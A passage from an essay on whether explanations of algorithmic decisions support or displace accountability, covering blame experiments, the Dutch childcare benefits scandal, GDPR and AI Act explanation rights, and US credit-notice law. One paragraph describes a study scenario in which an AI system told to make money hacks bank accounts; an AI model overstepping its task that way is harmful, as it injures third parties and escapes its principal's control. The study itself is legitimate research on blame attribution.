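4. Anyone can check the proof, and a court can order the organisation to open the envelope.

A bank could use this to show that it had judged every applicant by the same model and hadn't altered it to refuse someone the manager disliked. It wouldn't need to know why the model gave anyone a particular score. With additional proofs, it could also show that the model had certain properties, such as not receiving race as an input. But the forum still has to judge whether the rule is acceptable. In Robodebt, the government applied one rule to everybody, so it would have passed a test of consistency.

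Under strict liability, a person who causes an injury has to pay for it even if they did nothing wrong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that this makes a defendant's explanation irrelevant to whether they are liable. In the United States, someone hurt by a badly designed product can get compensation without anyone asking how the manufacturer chose the design. The manufacturer has an incentive to test its products, and it usually has more expertise to do this than its customers do.

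Strict liability works well for a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, because the injury is obvious. It works badly for loans, because if nobody can tell whether a refusal was right, the bank would have to compensate everyone it refuses or no one. A regulator could still fine the bank for refusing one group more often than another with similar finances, but an individual applicant would probably get nothing. Strict liability therefore has much the same limits as judging a model by its accuracy, since both depend on people recognising a bad outcome.

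Floridi and colleagues also recommended audits for unfair bias, an AI ombudsperson, and compulsory liability insurance for certain kinds of AI product. These arrangements need little explanation of how the AI works. An insurer has to know how often a product causes harm and how much the harm costs, but it can set a price without knowing why each failure happened. Less reliable products would then cost more.

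Buijsman replies that holding someone to account should also prevent the same mistake from happening again. Having to pay compensation gives a company a reason to fix its model, but its engineers still need to know what to fix. He concedes that explanations may help them less than one might hope. Patterns in a model's mistakes sometimes reveal the cause without an explanation, and even engineers who know the cause may be able to do little except retrain the model with different data. Explanations are still useful for repairs, but a court can hold a company responsible before anyone knows what to repair.

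### When nobody seems responsible

Opacity might also threaten accountability by leaving nobody who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. The makers of a learning machine may be unable to do either, because the machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned. If its user can't predict or control it either, there is a "responsibility gap".

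*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* describes several replies to the problem of responsibility gaps. Deborah Johnson holds that these gaps result from human decisions, since people choose to build and use systems they can't control. Others propose that someone should accept responsibility in advance, as Volvo did in 2015 when it promised to accept liability for crashes of its cars in autonomous mode. If a bank has to answer for deciding to use a model it doesn't understand, the bank must justify the model's opacity and can't use it as an excuse.

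It can still be hard to find out who made the relevant decisions. The same article adopts a proposal by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues that organisations should keep records from commissioning a system until any investigation of it. The records would cover what problem the system was meant to solve, where its data came from, and who approved it. They would give a forum an account of what people did, which a list of the model's most important inputs doesn't provide. But the proposal requires more planning than adding a post hoc tool, and an organisation that expects trouble has a motive to keep vague records.

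### Systems that seem to answer for themselves

The 2022 article, by Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača, Jin Keun Jeong and Meeyoung Cha, contains the fullest argument that explanations can displace accountability:

1. People decide how much to blame someone partly by judging the reasons that person acted on.
2. A system that gives post hoc explanations seems to have reasons, and so seems capable and intentional.
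3. People are therefore likely to blame the system itself.
4. Explanations that tell decision subjects what they could have done differently make them seem to have been in control, even when they had little real control.
5. People are therefore likely to hold decision subjects partly responsible too.
6. Designers choose what the explanations contain, so they can use both effects to avoid blame.

For example, a bank might write to an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had saved another 5,000 euros. This could be useful advice, but it presents the refusal as a result of her saving too little and doesn't mention that the bank chose the threshold.

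The authors accept that explainable systems are necessary for using algorithms responsibly, but they prefer interpretable models to post hoc explanations because interpretability draws attention to what designers do during development. They also suggest that systems could be required to state that they have no intentions of their own. Above all, they want laws that define the duties of designers, users and decision subjects before anything goes wrong, because they doubt that designers will accept responsibility voluntarily.

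Much of the argument depends on how people react to explanations. The 2022 article cited research showing that people blame machines and that they judge agents by their reasons. It did not test whether explaining a decision shifts blame from people to machines.

### Who gets the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) then tested this in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, which reports three experiments with 1,153 people in total. In the first, an AI system rejected a job applicant called Taylor. Some participants read that the system had given no explanation, some that it had cited her lack of experience, and some that it had rejected her because she was a woman. They then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved. The other two experiments concerned a hospital whose system gave a patient low priority, and in some versions the patient died.

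Across the three experiments, an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed the system, its developer or its user. The discriminatory explanation made them blame the developer more, and to a lesser extent the user, but did not increase blame for the system. So the only explanation that clearly affected blame directed it towards humans, contrary to the 2022 article's prediction.

Blaming the machine didn't seem to protect its developer either. Participants who said that the machine had made the decision, or was to blame for it, blamed the machine about 1.8 points more than others did, and the developer about 0.3 points more. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't support the worry that developers escape blame when people blame AI.

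The experiments leave an important part of the argument untested, because participants did not rate how much Taylor was to blame. The explanations also didn't tell her what she could have done differently, and explanations that do so are the most likely to make her seem in control. Lima and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. So explanations may sometimes reduce blame for humans, though these experiments give little reason to expect it in general.

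Participants could also give everyone the maximum rating, so they could blame the machine without blaming anyone else less. A court dividing compensation, by contrast, has to make the shares add up to 100%. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors and divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it, and the AI system itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

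Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript had begun with the same division: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. They dealt with the AI's 15% very differently. The last two columns show what their answers would mean for a loss of 100,000 dollars if the victim's compensation falls in proportion to her own fault and each defendant pays only its own share:

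| Juror | Victim's fault | Company's fault | User's fault | Victim can recover | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Enlarged everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Shifted fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user rather than the company. Much of this happened because people enlarged all the shares in proportion, as the second juror did. But in 26 of 95 answers, the victim or user received more than a proportional share of the fault and the company received less. The researchers had no comparison group that divided the fault again without new information, so some of these changes may just reflect people answering differently when asked twice.

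None of the jurors received an explanation from the AI, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations cause blame to shift. It does show that the victim loses money when jurors assign her fault that they had first assigned to a machine, so explanations would reduce her compensation if they shifted blame in this way. The researchers suggest making a company that used AI carelessly liable for everything the victim can recover, even if others share the fault. In the third juror's case, the victim could then get 75,000 dollars from the company even if the user had no money. She would still lose 25,000 dollars for her own share of the fault.

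People also blame machines that don't explain themselves. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which someone asked an AI system to make money and it hacked bank accounts. Participants blamed the system more than the person who gave it the task. The system's independent choice of a harmful method seems to have been enough to attract blame. As companies give AI systems more freedom to act, they may find it easier to blame the machine, whether or not it can explain itself.

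### Where the effort goes

Demands for explanation could also draw attention from accountability without causing any confusion about blame, if researchers and regulators spent their time on explanations and neglected everything else. There are some signs of this. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) describes explicability as ensuring that a system is transparent and explainable, and puts accountability under the prevention of harm. Of the 183 publications it reviews, 47 concern transparency and explainability and 23 accountability.

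These numbers are weak evidence, because Kowald and colleagues selected publications to give an overview and did not count everything in the field. Explainability is also partly an engineering problem, so one would expect more technical papers about it. The counts don't establish displacement, which would require evidence that some of this effort would otherwise have gone into audits, appeals or liability.

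The history of the principle also counts against the strongest version of the charge. Floridi and colleagues made accountability half of explicability. They called for courts to be able to scrutinise algorithmic decisions, as well as for the audits, ombudsperson and insurance mentioned above. If later organisations adopted only the intelligibility half, the fault lies more with them than with the principle. But combining the two halves in one principle may have made it easier to neglect accountability, because a company can claim to follow the principle when it has only installed an explanation tool.

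A bank also has a financial reason to prefer explanations. Adding LIME to a model is cheap and doesn't oblige the bank to change any decisions, whereas an independent appeals panel costs more and may overturn refusals. If a regulator accepts either as proof of responsible use, the bank will probably choose LIME. Explanations then draw attention away from accountability because the regulator treats them as a substitute for appeals, which it can avoid by requiring both.

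### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, an opaque model and harsh officials harmed people through the same benefits system. The tax administration paid parents childcare benefits in advance and checked some of the claims afterwards. A learned model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators, which the authority found unlawful and discriminatory. In 2018, the administration also still held data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people. The authority later fined it 2.75 million euros.

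Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who examined high-scoring applications received no information about why the scores were high. Affected parents didn't know that their nationality had made a check more likely. Opacity seems to have mattered here, because an official who saw nationality among the reasons could have objected to it.

But once officials had found a problem, what happened to parents depended on how the administration interpreted the law, not on the model. The administration held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had no right to any benefit. Suppose childcare cost 12,000 euros a year, the benefit covered 10,000, and a mother had receipts for only 1,500 of the 2,000 she had to pay. She would have to repay all 10,000 euros. If the administration had reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing 500 euros,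 she would have owed about 417. The country's highest court for such cases accepted the harsher interpretation until October 2019.

Some families came under suspicion for reasons unrelated to the risk model. In 2017, the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the administration had stopped because a fraud team suspected their childminding agency. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not have helped these families understand their cases. When parents asked for their files, officials gave them pages that were largely blacked out. This secrecy had nothing to do with the complexity of a model. Also in 2017, a legal adviser inside the administration wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but the memo became public only in 2020.

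In the main inquiry, which reported in December 2020, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts, rather than the model, for what it called "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned the following month, although the same prime minister led the next one. The state promised affected parents at least 30,000 euros each.

The Data Protection Authority discovered that the model used nationality without explaining to each parent how she was scored. It could do this because it had the power to demand documents and someone could tell it which facts the model received. A regulator may therefore need to understand some things about a model even when it doesn't need the reasons for each output.

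In December 2022, the Dutch government opened a public register of the algorithms it uses. Such a register can help journalists and regulators find future models that use nationality. It would have done little for the mother with the missing receipts, who needed a court willing to rule that 500 euros did not justify reclaiming 10,000 euros.

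## What the law requires to be explained in high-stakes decisions

People denied a loan, a job or a benefit often have a legal right to some explanation. Under EU data protection law, this right depends on whether a machine made the decision by itself. Under the EU's AI Act, it depends on whether the decision-maker used certain kinds of AI. Under US credit law, being refused credit is enough to give the applicant this right.

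### What the GDPR says

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

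Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention an explanation. Article 15, which lets people ask what an organisation does with their data, comes closer to requiring one. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, its answer must include "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret EU law but don't create rights by themselves.

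Scholars disagreed about what this meant even before the GDPR applied. In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, the future leader of AI4People, replied that it would not, because the legislators had left explanation out of Article 22. On their reading, Article 15 required only a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in 2017 that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. Under the narrower reading, a bank could tell all loan applicants that its model considers income and debts without telling any of them why it had refused them.

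Credit agencies could also avoid explaining by saying that they had only calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision. The bank could then say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. In the SCHUFA case, named after a German credit agency, the EU's highest court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out, the judgment did not settle how much information the person being scored should get.

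### A phone contract for ten euros a month

That question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that complying would reveal a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019, a federal court found that this information did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

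That ruling was final, but the agency gave her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, refused because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court noticed that the agency's account seemed to be false. The agency had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month.

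The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that CK should receive:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted her to see the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

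The Court of Justice instead held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a form she can understand, and she must be able to understand which of her personal data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The agency can't refuse on the grounds that the calculation is complicated. If the result it sent her differed from the one it actually reached, it must explain the difference.

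The Court also held that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that a country can't decide every such case in advance. Seeing the material can also help a judge find out whether the company is keeping an understandable rule secret or can't explain its own model.

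When the Court ruled in February 2025, more than five years had passed since the final decision in CK's favour, and her case still had to go back to Vienna. Data protection authorities can fine companies up to 20 million euros or 4% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating rights like hers, and people can claim compensation. Yet for years the forum that judged the agency's conduct did not make it comply.

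### Explaining an opaque score

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone like CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out even for an opaque model by rerunning the model with altered data. The GDPR therefore seems to allow some post hoc explanations.

It doesn't allow all of them, because the explanation has to describe what the company "actually applied". A letter based on LIME's straight line could give an applicant the wrong figure for how much debt she has to pay off, as in the earlier example, while rerunning the model would give the right one. The test also excludes a justification that played no part in the decision, though Babic and colleagues would accept such a justification.

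Even a true statement about one change that would have altered a decision can leave out a lot. Suppose an agency tells an applicant that she would have got a contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. That could be correct even if the model had also counted her sex against her. A list of the data used would include her sex, but it wouldn't show whether other data acted as a stand-in for ethnicity.

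Robbins would forbid opaque models wherever people are owed reasons. The Court's ruling supports a weaker rule. Complexity is no excuse, so a company that can't explain its model's decisions at all can't lawfully use the model to make them. But the Court describes a modest explanation, which companies could give for many opaque models. If a company had to report everything that influenced the score, it could comply only by avoiding opaque models, as Robbins proposes, but the Court didn't ask for that.

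Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. This would permit more automated decisions, though it wouldn't by itself remove the duty to explain them. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, which did not change Article 22.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

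The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a right to explanation of its own. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online version of the provision, it applies when:

1. an organisation takes a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act
2. the decision has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way
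3. that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights

The person can then demand that the organisation that used the AI system provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

The systems in Annex III include those used in employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services such as credit, and the administration of justice. The right to an explanation doesn't cover the annex's second item, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes as safety components for critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. EU or national law can create other exceptions.

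Some systems used for these purposes don't count as high-risk because they do only minor or preparatory work. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the example of a program that organises CVs into a searchable database. A program that profiles applicants, for instance by scoring them, can't use this exemption. The company that supplies the system decides first whether the exemption applies. Since July 2026, it hasn't had to publish its reasons, but it must still record them and show them to the authorities on request, so the authorities can still hold it to account.

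Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. AlgoSoc has published an argument that this may limit Article 86's practical effect. Article 86 should matter mostly when a person makes the final decision with AI's help. If a loan officer reads a model's score and then really judges the case herself, her decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the applicant could still use Article 86.

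The duty to explain the AI's role could address an omission in one of Buijsman's examples. An insurer used a model to choose which claims an employee would examine, but the employee's letter to a rejected customer didn't mention the model. If a bank sorted loan applications in the same way, Article 86 might oblige it to tell applicants that a model had selected their applications for closer examination. The bank could object that the loan officer never saw the model's output and so didn't base her decision on it, but this defence would be weak if the bank approved all other applications automatically.

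It is less clear how much the bank would have to say about the score itself. The bank might write that a model had rated the applicant low and that the officer had then considered her debts, without explaining the rating. BEUC argues that the Court's reasoning about CK applies here too, since both laws use the word "meaningful" and explanations under both should let people exercise their rights. If judges accept this, the bank would have to explain how the model reached the rating. On a narrower reading, the bank could keep a completely opaque model as long as a person could give reasons for the final decision.

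### Whether Article 86 already applies

Most of the AI Act's duties for the systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise AI. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates high-risk systems too heavily, writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels had only given itself more time.

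The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These determine which systems are high-risk, what requirements they must meet, and what the companies that make or use them must do. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't cover it and it has applied since 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* likewise says that the amending regulation doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't address.

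So far, however, Article 86 probably entitles hardly anyone to an explanation. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to users of a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date of December 2027 only if its design changes significantly from then on. This rule covers every system in use in December 2026. On a literal reading, a bank using one of them owes no explanation under Article 86, and it might never owe one if the design stays the same. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, so a bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

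New customers can benefit from the exemption too, because it depends on when the first unit of a system reached the market. Suppose a company sells a credit-scoring system to one bank in November 2027 and sells the same design to 50 more banks in 2029. All 51 banks would be exempt. CMS, in a guide that Microsoft promoted, calls this "a strategically valuable opportunity" to gain time. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change to its design. If it does, banks that update their models regularly would soon lose the exemption.

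A court might interpret the exemption more narrowly. Its stated purpose is to give suppliers of high-risk systems enough time, which hardly justifies denying an applicant an explanation from her bank. But the wording exempts users as well as suppliers and refers to the whole Act apart from its prohibitions.

Public authorities using high-risk systems designed for them must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A tax administration with a risk model like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal could therefore have no duty under the Act to explain the model's role to parents until then. In the meantime, parents would have to rely on the GDPR, which may not help them if an official makes the final decision.

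If an organisation refuses to give someone an explanation it owes them, they can complain to the national authority that supervises AI. Each country sets its own penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several countries had still not appointed all the necessary authorities in summer 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that consumer organisations can now also bring collective actions under the Act.

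### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application normally has to notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach the required score isn't enough. If the lender breaks these rules, she can sue for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000, and regulators can take action.

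The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to be true. A lender that uses a scoring system must name factors the system actually scored, and it can't leave out a main reason because it looks strange. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was a main reason, the lender must mention it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without saying that she had lived at her address too briefly, so she learns which factor hurt her application but not whether it was a good one to use.

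Lenders can also choose how to identify the main reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the points for two factors are as follows:

| | Debts | Time in current job |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 10 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 30 | 25 |
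| Average of all applicants | 40 | 28 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, she is 10 points short on debts and 15 short on time in her job, so time in her job is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 20 points short on debts and 18 short on time in her job, so her debts are the main reason. The same difficulty arises when LIME and SHAP disagree, but here the law accepts both answers. The difference matters little with two factors, because the lender would probably list both. With 300 factors and room for about four reasons, the two comparisons could produce quite different letters.

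In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in guidance on complex algorithms that a lender can't excuse missing or vague reasons by saying its model is too opaque to understand. The Bureau also warned that post hoc methods only approximate a model. A lender that uses them has to be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with some models. In further guidance in 2023, the Bureau said that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on a standard form if the real reason isn't there.

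The bureau has withdrawn much of its guidance since 2025, so these documents may no longer show how it enforces the law in late 2026. But the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B and doesn't depend on the guidance. A lender that can't find out the main reasons for its model's decisions can't write a truthful notice, so following Robbins's advice to use a readable model would be its only way to comply. A lender could keep using an opaque model if it can test its post hoc explanations against that model.

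### Decisions or technology

The three rules compare as follows:

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significant decision made solely by automated means | A significant decision based on output from a listed AI system | A refusal of credit |
| Applies to rule-based programs | Yes | Only some | Yes |
| Applies if a person decides without any software | No | No | Yes |
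| What the person learns | The procedure and principles actually applied | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific main reasons |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the data processing | The organisation using the system | The lender |

US credit law fits Robbins's first argument best. A loan officer who rejects an applicant after reading a paper file must give her the same kind of reasons as a bank that uses a neural network. The two EU rules don't require the loan officer to give reasons, although other laws may.

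A rule that applies only to particular technology can miss cases like Australia's Robodebt scheme. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and a program that just averages income, as Robodebt's did, probably wouldn't qualify. Someone who received an unlawful bill from such a program would then have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR would cover the bill if no official had taken part in the decision.

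However, Robbins's argument about harmless uses has little force against these laws, because none of them requires an explanation for a chess move or a translated menu. CK's case shows that the threshold for requiring an explanation can still be fairly low, since she was refused a contract worth 120 euros a year. But a person without a phone contract may struggle to find work or deal with her bank, so the price is a poor measure of how much the refusal affected her.

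The Court justified the EU's right to an explanation partly by the particular risks that automated processing poses to people's rights. Because the EU rule mentions the technology, a bank also knows to arrange for explanations before it starts using an opaque model. American lenders know to do the same, even though their rule doesn't mention technology, because they know they will have to write the letter.

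### Duties that don't explain an output

Much of the AI Act concerns the conduct of companies rather than the reasons for particular decisions. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Some organisations that use these systems will also have to assess how the systems affect fundamental rights. A bank could do most of this without knowing why its model refused a particular applicant. If an authority later investigated the bank, it would learn from the records who had tested the model and what they had known about its mistakes.

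The EU postponed these duties. From August 2026 to December 2027, the Act formally gives people a right to an explanation, but most of the duties that would make companies answerable for their systems don't yet apply. This gap seems to be an accident of where Article 86 is in the Act, since the stated reasons for the delay were late standards and missing authorities. It still looks like what critics fear when they say that explanations displace accountability.

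The gap also makes explanations harder to provide. A bank that buys its model needs the supplier to tell it how the model works, but the Act's requirement that suppliers give users this information is one of the duties postponed until December 2027. Until then, the bank has to get it through its contract.

In July 2026, the European Union also gave the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers. The office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to keep documents or give it access to a system. It can also fine companies, and it must publish its decisions. To make a company cooperate, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

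This comes much closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than a letter to an applicant does. But most banks and employers will not deal with the AI Office. They remain under national supervision, which depends on whether their country has appointed an authority and given it enough staff.

An authority that enforces anti-discrimination law can also obtain the same documentation about an AI system through the national AI supervisor, which must request it from the company if necessary. The amended Act also lets companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A bank needs such data to compare how often its model refuses applicants from different groups, as Krishnan recommends, but the new provision doesn't oblige it to make the comparison. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but that duty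 is also postponed until December 2027.

### Why authorities keep the duty to explain

Even if records and inspections do more for accountability, individuals may still need explanations to exercise their legal rights. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that the GDPR rights to express a view on an automated decision and to contest it would not fully protect someone who didn't understand the reasons for the decision. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

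American legislators had partly different aims. They wanted notices to show people how to improve their chances of getting credit, and they expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons. Notices can serve the second aim even if applicants do nothing with them. A bank manager who knows that staff will have to give "age of automobile" as a reason to thousands of people may ask whether the model should use it.

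BEUC also expects explanations to deter companies from using unfair criteria. It wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they think no explanation is due. Someone who suspects a violation could then complain to the authority that supervises AI. This would partly answer Edwards and Veale's objection that a right to explanation leaves too much work to individuals. People wouldn't need to know they could ask for an explanation, though they would still have to read it and make any complaint themselves.

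Collective actions could reduce the work further. Suppose ten applicants send a consumer organisation their refusal letters, which all list the same improper factor. The organisation could use these explanations as evidence in a case for everyone the bank had refused on that ground, including people who no longer have their letters. Applicants wouldn't need the knowledge or money to bring their own cases.

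This works only if the letters are true. CK had reason to doubt the agency's account because it showed very good credit standing, yet the phone company had refused her. Someone who receives a false but plausible reason has no such clue. To catch such mistakes, an authority would have to check a sample of the letters against the model.
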